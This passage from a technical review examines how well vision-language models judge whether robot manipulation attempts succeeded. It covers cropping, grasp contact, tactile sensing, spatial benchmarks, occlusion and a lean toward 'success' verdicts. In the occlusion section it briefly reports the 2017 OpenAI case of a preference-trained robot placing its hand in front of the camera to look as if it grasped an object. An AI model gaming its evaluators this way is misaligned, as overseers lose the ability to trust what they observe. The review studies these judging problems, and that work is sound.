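Veikherman and colleagues also increased the models' attention to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. The difference supports their diagnosis, but three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained, which suggests that a model often can't use the evidence even when it contains it.

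The encoder still matters. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025), a VLM with a better-trained CLIP encoder learned faster to answer questions about charts, though the advantage shrank as the language model got more training. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disabled parts of the processing in three CLIP-based VLMs and found that the language model could largely make up for a weakened encoder. The two components share the work, so errors probably can't be divided between them in fixed proportions.

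When a robot judge misses a large, easily named detail, such as the color of a block, the error more likely comes from the language model than from the vision encoder. The source is much less clear when the judge misjudges contact. Veikherman and colleagues chose color, material and shape because each can be determined from the object alone, whereas contact is a relation between two objects. The encoders did keep the information in the circle test, which involves such a relation, but that test has no shadows, reflections or fingers blocking the view. These internal studies also used small models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, because researchers can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models in the same way.

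### Showing the judge only the part that matters

Navasardyan and colleagues ran an experiment on robot recordings that bears on these explanations. If the judge overlooks a small region of a wide shot, cropping to that region should help.

1. A first model, the localizer, receives four frames spanning the attempt, along with the instruction. It draws one rectangle around the region that should settle whether the attempt worked. It doesn't know the outcome, so the rectangle can't give the answer away.
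2. Software cuts the pictures from fixed cameras down to that rectangle. Pictures from wrist cameras and other moving cameras stay whole.
3. A second model judges the attempt with the same prompt, number of frames and settings as before.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It fixed 223 wrong verdicts and broke 160 right ones, a net gain of 63 on more than 2,100 attempts. The improvement is small but probably real, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time if cropping were as likely to break a verdict as to fix one.

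The effect varied a lot by source. These are six of the fourteen.

| Recordings | Full frame | Cropped | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in a simulator | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
| Policies under test at several laboratories | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
| Remote-controlled arms, 15 groups of skills | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| Remote-controlled assembly | 0.567 | 0.591 | 12 | 9 |
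| Household scenes, start and end frames only | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| A policy moving items between bins | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |

About half of the net gain comes from the simulator recordings in the first row, where the camera shows a wide workspace and the object that decides the verdict is small. Even there, the benefit depended on the judge, as Gemma-4-31B-it's score stayed at 0.727 on the same recordings with the same rectangles. Over all sources, Gemma's score rose from 0.768 to 0.787 with Gemini's rectangles, but only to 0.775 with its own.

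The losses are harder to explain. In half of the household failures, the robot handled the wrong object, and a tight crop could remove the right one from view. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the losses on the bins. Some of the changed verdicts may be noise, since Gemini's answers also varied between two uncropped runs. *LookWise* (2026) describes a similar problem outside robotics, where cropping pictures that were already easy to interpret sometimes led models to a wrong answer.

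#### Why cropping helps

Cropping helps VLMs perceive small details in general. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), it made two older VLMs more accurate on questions about small details without making them less accurate on questions about larger ones. But *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) pointed out that a crop both indicates where to look and can make the detail itself easier to perceive.

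Navasardyan and colleagues tried to separate these effects, using Gemini's rectangles and Gemma as the judge. The untouched frame scored 0.768 and the ordinary crop scored 0.787. When they kept the full frame but blacked out everything outside the rectangle, the score was 0.784. When they enlarged the crop to the size of the original frame, it was only 0.774.

Blacking out the surroundings brought most of the improvement, even though the decisive region covered no more patches than before. Enlarging the crop, which spreads the region over more patches, brought the least. For these recordings, the surroundings therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than the size of the patches. *SemVink* (2025) found a similar effect in pictures with hidden content. VLMs missed the content at full resolution, where background detail took up most of their attention, but found it when the pictures were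 shrunk.

The blackout result fits the view that the evidence is often present but unused. It doesn't prove this, because the differences between the versions are small and the encoder combines information across patches. Blacking out the background may therefore have also changed how the encoder represented the gripper, in which case the encoder contributed to the original errors.

Cropping can't recover a slip that happened between two frames, because it adds no frames, and it can't reveal anything hidden from the camera. It also helped little with the hardest recordings. On assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts have connected, Gemini still misjudged about four in ten attempts after software had cropped the fixed camera views to the region that should have shown whether the attempt succeeded.

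## Missed contact and failed grasps

A gripper holding a drawer handle looks almost the same from across a table as one whose fingers have stopped a millimeter short of it. The gripper and the object usually hide the point of contact from the camera. The camera can record the effects of contact, but the clearest effect often comes later, when the arm moves and the object either moves with it or stays put.

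Robots often fail in this ambiguous way. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four policies on a two-armed robot doing household tasks. When objects were in unfamiliar positions, two of the policies still brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, then failed because of a small misalignment at the grasp. With a sponge, the misalignment was less than a centimeter. The robot's overhead camera takes 640 × 480 pixel images of a workbench one meter square. If the short side of the image exactly spans the bench, a centimeter takes up about five pixels, so the misalignment that made the robot miss the sponge would take up fewer. Cameras on the robot's wrists get closer, but the fingers can block their view.

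### Signs that a grasp has held

A person watching a recording can look for four cues. A judge that works from camera images receives some of them only in part.

| Cue | What a person looks for | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared motion | The object moves with the gripper | Visible if frames fall both before and during the movement |
| Deformation | A soft object bulges or creases between the fingers | Often a few pixels, and nothing at all with a rigid object |
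| Jaw width | The fingers stop at the object's width instead of closing fully | A picture of the fingers, usually without the robot's own measurement |
| Object left behind | The object is still where it started | Usually visible in the last frame, unless something hides it |

An object moving with the gripper is strong evidence of a grasp, but it can mislead because a gripper can push a box across a table without holding it. An object left behind is the easiest cue for recognizing a failed grasp, since it stays in view after the failure.

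Jaw width is the cue that a judge most needlessly lacks, because many robots already measure the distance between their fingers. Fingers that close on a four-centimeter block stop four centimeters apart instead of meeting, as they would after a miss. On a thin handle the difference may be only a few millimeters, which a sensor in the gripper can detect more easily than a distant camera. The measurement can't settle every case, because fingers jammed against the rim of a mug also stop early, and fingers holding a sheet of cloth nearly meet.

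Judges sometimes miss a failed grasp even when the evidence stays in view. In one of FailBench's staged household failures, the robot drops an apple meant for a bowl about 63 seconds into the recording. Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B-it still answered "success", and that its reasoning text describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Poor visibility of contact can't explain that error, because even if the drop happened between two frames, the bowl is empty in every later frame, including the last one the model received.

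In their informal look at the errors, Navasardyan and colleagues also found that judges mostly caught a robot handling the wrong object but mostly missed jaws that closed on nothing and grasps that slipped. In the paper's summary, they state as a firm finding that accuracy approaches chance when the outcome depends on contact. In the appendix, however, they describe the pattern as their reading of the examples rather than a measurement, because they never sorted the benchmark by the kind of evidence each recording requires. The main numbers behind the pattern come from a single source of assembly recordings.

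### The assembly recordings

REASSEMBLE is a 2025 dataset in which people remotely control a robot arm to assemble and take apart components on a standard test board. Its 153 long recordings divide into about 4,551 actions, of which 516 failed. Navasardyan and colleagues drew 64 failures and 60 successes from the dataset's test portion, aiming for eight failures of each of eight labelled types: align, pull, grasp, twist, approach, lift, release and push. Each judge received two outside views and one from the wrist.

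The 13 judges averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.52. This average makes the task look slightly harder than it is, because some judges give nearly the same answer every time. But the six general-purpose VLMs still averaged only 0.54. A majority vote of the three strongest judges reached 0.55, below the best single score of 0.60.

That score, from Gemini 3 Flash, is the highest only in the main results. Gemma scored 0.58 there, 0.608 in a second run on the same uncropped recordings, 0.634 with cropped pictures, and 0.652 when software blacked out everything outside the decisive region. With so few recordings, a score near 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the rise to 0.652 could be luck, and even the best judges are hard to distinguish from chance.

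One possible reason for these scores is contact that the cameras can't show. Navasardyan and colleagues also suggest the high precision needed to handle small parts and a lack of knowledge specific to the board.

Cropping helped only slightly on these recordings, and enlarging the crop brought Gemma to just 0.617, so the clutter around the small parts probably isn't the main obstacle. The parts may be too small for the cameras to capture clearly, and neither cropping nor enlarging can restore detail that the recording lacks.

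A judge could miss a failure even in a clear picture if it lacks information about what the correct result looks like. Without information about how far a fully seated connector sticks out, it can't recognize one that is halfway in, and a person new to the board would have the same difficulty. A simple test, which the FailBench experiments don't include, would be to show the judge a photograph of each part correctly assembled. This explanation is weaker for a failed grasp or lift, because anyone can understand what success requires.

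Separate scores for the eight types would help identify the problem. If judges did well on grasping and lifting but badly on aligning and twisting, the trouble would lie more with fine tolerances or knowledge of the board than with contact in general. Navasardyan and colleagues don't report such scores, and eight failures of each type would be too few to settle the question anyway. Clip length may also contribute, because each clip covers one action from a longer recording and doesn't show whether the next step went wrong, which is often how a person discovers that a part was loose.

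Judges can detect at least some failed grasps, as results on another FailBench source show. Gemma scored 0.95 on RoboFAC's real-robot recordings of staged mistakes, with three wrong verdicts out of 60. Ten of the 30 failures in the sample are grasping errors, so Gemma caught at least seven of them, using one outside camera. Staged failures may be more obvious than natural ones, though, with the object left untouched on the table.

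The two sources suggest that judges do much better when a failure leaves an obvious trace than when a part looks the same whether or not it has connected. The test board itself could also make judging harder, and no published work separates the two effects.

### The drawer that stayed shut

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the shut-drawer attempt 5 out of 5, although the evidence of failure was much larger than a few pixels. Lee and colleagues asked the model for a detailed description of the video, as they had with the toy monkey.

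Most of the description is accurate. It identifies a light wooden box with a red front panel and a black handle, a yellow canister with a can of green beans on top, and some metal bowls. Its account of the gripper approaching from the upper right and lining up with the handle is plausible. But it then describes the fingers closing around the handle at five seconds and, in the last two seconds, the arm pulling back slightly, "dragging the wooden box with it by the handle". The recording doesn't show a secure grip or a moving drawer.

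Lee and colleagues conclude that the model filled in a typical story of a robot opening something instead of tracking what happened. The prompt they published supports this. It asks only for a description and doesn't mention pulling out a drawer, so the model apparently invented the grasp on its own. A false grasp in a neutral description is better evidence of a perceptual error than one in an argument for a high score.

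The description doesn't fully justify the score either. In it, the robot drags the whole box, which can slide across a table with its drawer still shut. Perhaps the model confused the box with the drawer, or perhaps the scoring query produced a different account of the video. Lee and colleagues treat the passage as a description of a successful pull, but a strict reader with only this text would not give the attempt a 5. The model probably misperceived the grasp and then scored the attempt generously.

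The model made the opposite error on a drawer that did open, and this error looks more purely perceptual. The model scored the attempt 2, and its description stops at three seconds with the gripper in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp it". That score would be reasonable if the attempt had ended there, but the model either ignored the last part of the video or never received it. Both descriptions give times in whole seconds, which would fit an input of about one frame per second. At that rate, a quick pull after the final frame would be missing from the input.

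Lee and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate mistakes, so they can't show how often a model reports a grasp that didn't happen. But they show that the same model can report nonexistent contact in one recording and miss real contact in another. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by making the judge stricter about every attempt.

### Touch, force and sound

Sensors on the robot can measure some of what the camera can't. *TacVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes touch sensors as detecting pressure, sideways force, the shape of the surface touched and the first signs of slipping.

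*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that works from touch alone. A sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers produces a map of how its surface deforms under pressure and sideways force. A neural network takes 16 pairs of these maps, spread over the attempt so far, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1.

The network was trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts. In a success lasting T steps, the target score at step t is t/T, so it is 0.5 halfway through. In a failure, the target is 0 throughout. The training data also includes parts of successful recordings played backwards, with targets that fall as the robot appears to undo its work. The network therefore learns to score letting go of an object early as lost progress.

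For each simulated task, Wu and colleagues trained the network on 200 successes and 800 failures. It gave much higher scores to successful attempts than to failed ones that it had not trained on. When they added its score to a policy's reward, the success rate rose from 34% to 56% for threading a nut in simulation and from 37% to 97% for picking up a cube on a real robot.

The nut result compares training with and without the touch score. For this experiment, Wu and colleagues switched off the visual reward and deliberately left out any reward for a stable grasp. The gain shows that touch supplied useful information the remaining reward lacked, but it doesn't show that touch works better than a VLM. They also report that combining touch with a visual reward improved results further, which suggests that each contributes something the other lacks.

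Most other recent experiments give touch data to the policy instead of the judge, so they provide only indirect evidence about judging. They also show that adding a touch sensor isn't enough. *TacPAC* (2026) tested policies on five real tasks that depend on contact, with 20 attempts per task. *VT-WAM* (2026) used six such tasks, and *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) used five, including screwing in a light bulb. The table gives success rates from these experiments.

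| Experiment | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| *TacPAC*: its own policy, average of five tasks | 22% | 64% |
| *TacPAC*: two other policies, same tasks | 36% | 22% |
| *VT-WAM*: two other policies, average of six tasks | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| *Feeling the Unexpected*: one policy, light bulb | 28% | 16% |

The second and third rows compare different policies, so touch may not explain the difference. The light-bulb result is cleaner because the same base policy got worse when researchers added ordinary touch features. *VT-WAM* suggests that a policy has to learn how contact changes over time, and its own policy, built to do that, reached 81.7%. In *Feeling the Unexpected*, the better method gave the policy the difference between expected and actual touch. A judge would probably need similar help, since general-purpose VLMs are trained on far fewer pressure maps than photographs.

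Current models can make some use of such data. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control robots directly, using camera images, readings of the robot's own state and, in some tests, touch. They report that the model used touch to correct its actions during a task. However, the success rates in simulation don't show how well the model judges success, because a program with access to the true state of the scene decided whether the task had succeeded, regardless of what the model concluded.

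FailBench could support a more direct test, because four of its sources include recordings of force and torque or of sound. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the hardest sources already contain a contact signal, but they gave the judges only images and the instruction because that is how people normally use these models. A click as a connector snaps into place, or a sharp rise in force as a peg reaches the bottom of its hole, might settle some of the assembly cases, though their results don't show how many.

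### Is video enough?

Wu and colleagues argue that visual rewards don't capture the firmness of a grasp or the direction of a force because cameras can't detect them. If they are right, better vision models will eventually reach a limit that only other sensors can overcome. Tian and colleagues consider this objection in their argument for collecting more recordings of failures. They agree that limited sensing is a problem, but they don't think it can explain why reward models score bad behavior so generously, since people judge the same behavior accurately without force or touch data.

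The evidence for that last point is weaker than it seems because the human scores come from RoboArena, where evaluators ran the tests themselves and could inspect a log of the robot's actions as well as the recording. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurately people judge contact from the images a VLM receives.

Another result from Tian and colleagues supports them better. When they added descriptions and video examples of failures to a GPT-5 judge's prompt, its agreement with human rankings rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing. Descriptions alone made little difference. They call the failures in these tasks visually "obvious" and include completely missing a grasp as an example. The judge had no extra sensor data about the attempts it scored, so it must previously have failed to use some of the evidence in them, unless the examples mainly taught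 it a stricter standard.

Camera position matters as well. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared policies that had touch with policies that had a wrist camera. Both kept their other cameras. The touch policies succeeded more often on all three tasks that depended heavily on contact, and the advantage was statistically significant on two. The advantage narrowed when the touch policies also had a wrist camera, which could mean that a close enough view supplies some of the same information. But the study used one robot and one training run, and its results don't explain why success rates were lower with the wrist camera on.

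Whether video is enough to reveal a failure probably depends on what happens after contact. When a robot fails to pick something up, the object stays behind, and another second or two of video will normally show it. For these failures, Tian and colleagues are mostly right, and the model's use of the images is the bigger problem. Wu and colleagues have the stronger case for failures such as a loose connector or a half-threaded nut, which may look finished from every available camera. The drawer belongs with the failed pickups because its front panel stayed shut in full view of the camera.

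## Wrong positions and hidden objects

Once a robot has picked up an object, the verdict often depends on one word in the instruction, such as "on", "in" or "left". In their informal reading of the FailBench errors, Navasardyan and colleagues list objects released in the wrong place among the failures that judges mostly miss. One example is the toy left at the opening of a drawer.

Judges can do well when people misplace the object on purpose. RoboFAC's staged failures include 20 wrong positions or orientations, and Gemma-4-31B-it caught at least 17 of them. But a person staging a mistake may put the object well away from its target, while a policy that almost works tends to miss by a little.

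### The monkey above the towel

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the gripper holding a toy monkey above a towel. Lee and colleagues print the model's full description of the video, which goes wrong only in the last step. The model correctly describes the monkey as "directly above" the towel, so it doesn't seem to have confused "above" with "on". But it then adds that the gripper lowers the toy and places it on the towel, which the recording doesn't clearly show. The description mentions the fingers opening before the grasp, but not at the end, when they would have to open to release the toy.

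A single picture gives surprisingly little evidence about height. Suppose a camera looks down at a table at an angle. An object held above the table covers the same spot in the picture as an object lying farther from the camera, and the distance between the two positions is:

shift = height above the table / tan(downward angle of the camera)

When the camera looks down at 45 degrees, a toy held 5 cm up lines up with a toy lying 5 cm farther back. At 60 degrees the shift is about 3 cm. From directly overhead there is no shift, and the held toy differs mainly in size. If the camera is a meter above the table, the toy looks about 5% larger (100/95). A viewer therefore needs other cues, such as a shadow separate from the object, a dent in the towel, or fingers that are still closed.

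A camera near table height would show the gap directly. One FailBench source, a set of kitchen tasks with staged mistakes, includes both a high view and a near-table view, but the benchmark uses only the high one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 on those recordings and Gemma scored 0.75. The set contains many kinds of mistakes, so the missing view may explain only a few of the models' errors.

The size of the error in the monkey's score depends on whether the toy touched the towel. A lenient reader might give the attempt a 4 if it did. Otherwise the attempt earns at most a 3, because the scoring guidance from Lee and colleagues treats the main spatial relation as central to a task.

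RoboRewardBench probably tests the distinction between held and placed objects less than its size suggests. Many of its failures are successful videos paired with a new instruction, and GPT-5 mini, which planned those instructions, was prompted not to base the lower scores on whether the gripper had let go. The shortened videos are more relevant, because when a successful attempt is cut off just before the gripper lets go, its last frames look much like the end of the monkey recording. The main results combine both kinds of failure, so they don't show how often a judge mistakes a held object for a placed one.

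Some apparent spatial errors are disagreements about point of view. If a camera faces the robot from across the table, the robot's left is on the right side of the picture. The guidance from Lee and colleagues defines left and right from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base is out of view, so the meaning of "left" can change between two recordings of the same task. A judge without this rule could locate both objects correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

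### Which frame is closer to the goal

Position errors can also be much smaller than the gap under the monkey. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang et al., 2026) gives a gripper misaligned by one millimeter as an example of an error that can make a policy fail. In the sponge example, a centimeter takes up about five pixels in the overhead camera's image, so a millimeter would take up about half a pixel.

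They tested whether models notice small differences by showing them two frames and a description of the task, and asking which frame was closer to the goal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. There were two kinds of pairs:

- Both frames come from one successful attempt, and the later frame counts as closer.
- One frame comes from a success and the other from a failure that began with the same arrangement of objects. Both frames show the same moment, and the successful attempt's frame counts as closer.

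The simulated tasks involve moving items between a counter and a cabinet, sink or stove, or between a cabinet and a microwave. The real tasks are more varied and include cutting an apple, installing a bicycle brake rotor and turning a mug upright. This table shows average accuracy. GVL and ROVER prompt a VLM to estimate progress, and ProgressLM is a VLM trained to do so.

| Method | Eight simulated tasks | Eight real tasks |
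|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.9% | not reported |
| GVL | 53.1% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ProgressLM | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| ROVER | 72.1% | 62.9% |

The paper doesn't specify which version of Gemini 3 it used, and it cites a report on Gemini 2.5 for the model. Either way, the model is older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

Gemini's scores varied widely between tasks. In simulation, it scored 70.6% on moving items from the counter to the cabinet but 39.8% on moving them from the counter to the stove. On three of the eight tasks it scored between 39% and 43%, so it chose the wrong frame more often than the right one. A consistent preference for the wrong frame would suggest a blind spot, but the test pairs come from only seven successes and seven failures, apparently for each task, so one unusual recording could affect hundreds of pairs.

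On the real tasks, Gemini did best on cutting an apple, where progress visibly changes the object, with a score of 69.7%. On putting a kiwi in the center of a table, where success depends almost entirely on position, Gemini scored 51.0% and ROVER scored 49.0%.

Sudhakar and colleagues also varied the time between frames. The earlier progress methods, ROVER and ProgressLM, averaged 73% on the simulated tasks when frames were more than seven seconds apart, but 56% when they were roughly one to five seconds apart. The comparison did not include Gemini. The drop suggests that these methods can recognize the stages of a task but have difficulty with small changes within a stage.

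#### Pairs with no clear answer

In some of the pairs, it may be impossible to see which attempt is ahead. Sudhakar and colleagues pair successes with failures from the first moment of the attempt, when the objects are in the same places and the robot has hardly moved, but the successful attempt is still labeled as ahead.

A failed attempt can be ahead of a successful one early on. If a robot reaches a cup two seconds sooner but later drops it, its early frames show more progress, yet the labels rank the slower, successful robot higher. A model that judged those frames correctly would be marked wrong, which could account for some of Gemini's scores below 50%. Pairs from a single successful attempt have a milder version of this problem, because a robot sometimes backs away briefly to realign its gripper.

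These flaws probably don't explain most of Gemini's low score. If a share u of the pairs is impossible to answer, a judge gets about half of those right by luck, and its overall score is:

score = 0.5 × u + (accuracy on the other pairs) × (1 − u)

Gemini scored 54.7% on the simulated pairs. For it to be 75% accurate on the answerable ones, about 81% of the pairs would have to be unanswerable. But at most about 13% can be, because a judge that Sudhakar and colleagues trained on the policy's own successes and failures scored 93.6% on those tasks. Leaving out that many pairs would raise Gemini's score only to 55.4%.

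The 13% limit assumes that the trained judge was measuring progress. It could instead have learned early signs of how this policy fails, such as how the arm starts moving, which a person comparing two pictures would have no reason to count as progress. The formula also doesn't cover pairs whose labels are reversed. A human score on the same pairs would show how many are answerable, but Sudhakar and colleagues don't report one.

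### Spatial questions put to models and people

*ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,795 four-option questions about frames from real robot recordings. People answered 95.6% correctly, while the best of the 34 VLMs tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 58.4% correctly.

That gap overstates the problem for judges, because many of the questions have little to do with judging. In some, the model must choose the list of seven numbers that describes how the robot's hand moved. The most relevant questions show a frame before the action and one after it, and ask which instruction the robot carried out. In one example, the options are to put a candy bar on the left side of a shelf, on the right side of the shelf, to the right of the sink, or in the sink. The table gives accuracy on these questions for three public collections of robot recordings. Guessing would score 25%.

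| Collection | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 44.2% | 62.9% | 70.3% | 92.9% |
| BridgeData V2 | 52.2% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 99.4% |
| RT-1 | 57.1% | 71.4% | 77.8% | 96.0% |

Averaged over the three collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about 25% of the time and people about 4%. These models date from 2025. In some questions, the wrong options name a different object, so a model can reject them without working out where anything is.

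The models did much worse on questions about the direction of movement. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose a description such as moving along one axis while rotating clockwise around another, it scored 42.5% on DROID and 44.4% on BridgeData V2, while people scored about 95% on both. Part of this difference could come from the notation, because answering requires matching the picture to labeled axes. A judge doesn't need to do that to say whether a cup is upright.

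*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on pictures of simulated homes. The questions, again with four options each, are about direction, distance and size, and software works out the correct answers from the objects' positions in the simulator. Some questions use one image, and others require combining several images taken as the robot turns or moves.

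| Model | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| Molmo2-8B (open) | 51.8% | 36.8% |

GPT-6 Astra scores more than 17 points higher on single images than GPT-5, released a year earlier, so these abilities are improving quickly. The published results compare the model with guessing rather than with people, so they don't show how much of the gap to human performance remains.

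These scores may overstate how well the models would judge robots. Chen and colleagues filtered the questions by how clearly each relation holds, to avoid ambiguity. This makes the test fairer, but it tends to exclude the close cases that matter most for judging robots, such as an object that is almost centered or barely inside a drawer.

They also found that choosing the right answer and locating the right object are partly separate skills. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, answered 53.0% of the questions about manipulation tasks correctly, ahead of the larger Molmo2-8B at 50.0%. When asked to point to the object or place that an instruction described, the larger model pointed to the correct region 44.6% of the time and the smaller one only 26.8%. A correct verdict from a judge is therefore weak evidence that it found the object. A developer could check by asking the judge to mark the object's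 final position.

### What one camera leaves open

Sometimes the correct verdict depends on an object that the camera can't see because something else blocks its view. This is called occlusion, and robot arms cause it constantly because they have to reach over whatever they handle. A gripper can hide the object between its fingers, and the wall of a box can hide what is inside. Even when the object is partly visible, a single image may not show whether it is between the fingers or a few centimeters behind them.

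People who have only one view also make mistakes. In 2017, OpenAI described training a robot to grasp an object by having people compare clips of its behavior and favoring the behavior they preferred. The robot instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. This single anecdote gives no error rate, but it shows that an attentive person can misjudge a grasp when a successful grasp and a failed one look the same on camera.

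When a picture can't settle the question, a judge has to rely on what usually happens. Bayes' rule describes how it should combine that expectation with the evidence:

odds of success after viewing = odds before viewing × (chance of this picture if the attempt succeeded / chance of this picture if it failed)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, so the odds of success are 0.25. If the gripper hides the object completely, the picture is equally likely after a success or a failure, and the probability of success should stay at 20%. If the visible part of the scene is twice as likely after a success, the odds rise to 0.5 and the probability to 33%, so "failure" is still the better answer. For a judge that assumes a 90% success rate, the same picture would raise the odds from 9 to 18 and the probability to about 95%.

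These numbers are illustrative, but the expectation is plausible. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that VLMs may be biased toward judging robots successful because public robot datasets contain few failures. A developer who knows a policy's approximate success rate could include it in the prompt, but the judge would then be slower to detect improvements in the policy.

A yes-or-no question makes the problem worse because probabilities of 33% and 2% produce the same verdict. The person who labeled the public clips for RoboJev could also answer "unclear". A judge with that option could send hidden outcomes to a person or ask the robot to move its arm out of the way and take another picture.

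### Grapes from three cameras

Multiple views should settle many of these cases, but only if the judge combines them correctly. In FailBench's recording of the grapes, each of three cameras supplied one picture from the start of the attempt and one from the end. The grapes look held from the first camera, but the other two views show them lying on the table.

The judge received all six pictures and still answered success. Navasardyan and colleagues quote its reasoning that the "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws". Unlike the people in the 2017 case, this judge had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. The verdict may also contain a second error, because the task was to put food in a box and grapes in a gripper are not yet in a box, unless the instruction covered only the grasping step.

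The judge needs to find a position for the grapes that fits all three pictures. Grapes on the table, in line with the jaws as viewed from the first camera, fit all three, while grapes held in the jaws fit only the first. One clear view of a gap between the fingers and the grapes rules out a grasp, however convincing the other views look. Counting the cameras that favor each answer would also have given the right result here, two to one, but it is unreliable because two cameras on the same side of the robot can share the same misleading view and outnumber a third that shows the gap.

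It isn't clear how common this error is. The grapes example comes from a set of 139 attempts, on which Gemma scored 0.79 in the main test and 0.84 in a later run, or about 29 and 22 wrong verdicts. Navasardyan and colleagues don't count how many of these involve conflicting views, but they treat the failure to reconcile views as part of a wider tendency to judge ambiguous attempts as successful.

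Across FailBench, extra cameras don't go with higher scores. These are the averages for the 13 sources that contain both outcomes.

| Views per attempt | Sources | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Two or three | 6 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The sources with more cameras also contain harder tasks, so this doesn't mean that extra views are harmful. The assembly recordings have three views, and leaving them out raises the values in the second row to 0.75 and 0.73. The multi-camera sources also contain only natural failures, while several single-camera sources contain staged or constructed ones. A fair test would give a judge the same recordings twice, once with a single camera and once with all the cameras.

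The choice of camera also affects how well the judge answers. Bao and colleagues gave models one camera at a time and compared the robot's own view with outside views. Models consistently answered better with the robot's own view, by up to 23.8% on questions about which instruction the robot had carried out. A camera that moves with the hand stays close to the object, although the fingers can still block its view at the moment of contact. An outside camera is more useful for checking where the object ended up after the hand has moved away.

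Cropping the pictures can also hide the evidence. On the set that includes the grapes, Gemma scored 0.842 with uncropped pictures, 0.727 when software cropped them to a rectangle that Gemma had drawn, and 0.849 when Gemini had drawn the rectangle. Gemma probably drew its rectangles badly. Each attempt gets only one rectangle, which may contain the grapes in one camera's picture and miss them in another's, but Gemini's rectangles had the same limitation.

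The benchmarks give little information about hidden objects because they tend to exclude them. Lee and colleagues reject a video during their label check if the details needed to judge success aren't visible. Chen and colleagues check that objects are visible before using a question, and Bao and colleagues discard frames that are blurred, badly lit or missing the gripper.

The multi-image questions from Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the missing skill, because a model has to combine views from different positions. GPT-6 Astra scored about eight points lower on them than on the single-image questions, and Gemini 3 about seven points lower. The two sets contain different questions, so the need to combine views may not be the only reason for the drop. The objects in those scenes also stay still while the robot looks around, whereas a model judging a robot may have to work out what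 happened to an object that moved while the arm hid it.

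## Near-misses judged as successes

A near-miss looks right except for one small detail, so a judge has to give that detail more weight than the rest of the recording. To find out why judges fail at this, Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it wrote before its verdicts. In their examples, the model sometimes misses the decisive detail, sometimes identifies it but still answers "success", and sometimes describes something that the frames don't show.

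### How doubt becomes "success"

Gemma judged attempts successful even when a bowl sat upside down for the whole recording or a knife lay across the opening, so the robot could not have reached its goal. It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole but turned it only halfway. In these cases, the model seems to have checked that the robot made the right movements without checking the result.

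With the toy at the opening of the drawer, the model's output included the right question but never an answer to it. On a failed stacking attempt, the output ended with the question of whether there was any reason to believe the attempt had failed, and the answer was no. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the model judges an attempt successful unless there is proof that it failed. Under that rule, an unclear picture always leads to a verdict of success, because it doesn't prove that anything went wrong. If the rule required proof of success instead, the same picture would lead to a verdict of failure, even though the model had perceived the same things.

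Gemma made a worse error when it described the dropped apple as clearly visible in the bowl. It did so while verifying its own answer, so asking it to double-check would probably not have helped.

These errors probably need different remedies. A closer view might reveal a detail that the model missed, and a stricter rule might change the verdict when the model's answer includes doubts. But a stricter rule can't do much about the apple error, because that answer included none.

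The examples are weak evidence of how often any of this happens. The inspection had no fixed protocol, and nearly all the reasoning text came from one model. Navasardyan and colleagues write that this part of the paper makes no statistically supported claims, although they call the lean toward success a "systematic bias" in their summary. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined its verdict.

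### Which way the errors lean

The main FailBench scores don't separate false positives from false negatives, but the published overlaps between judges' errors make an estimate possible. Nearly all of RoboFAC-7B's roughly 980 errors are on successful attempts, so if another judge shares an error with it, that error is almost certainly a false negative. This gives:

overlap with RoboFAC-7B ≈ false negatives / (false positives + 980)

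Gemma has an overlap of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 0.76 over all attempts. The only error counts that fit both figures are about 190 false positives among the 1,176 failures and 325 false negatives among the 1,021 successes. The table gives estimates made the same way for other judges, and the percentages are probably right to within a few points. All of these models are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

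| Judge | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 33% |
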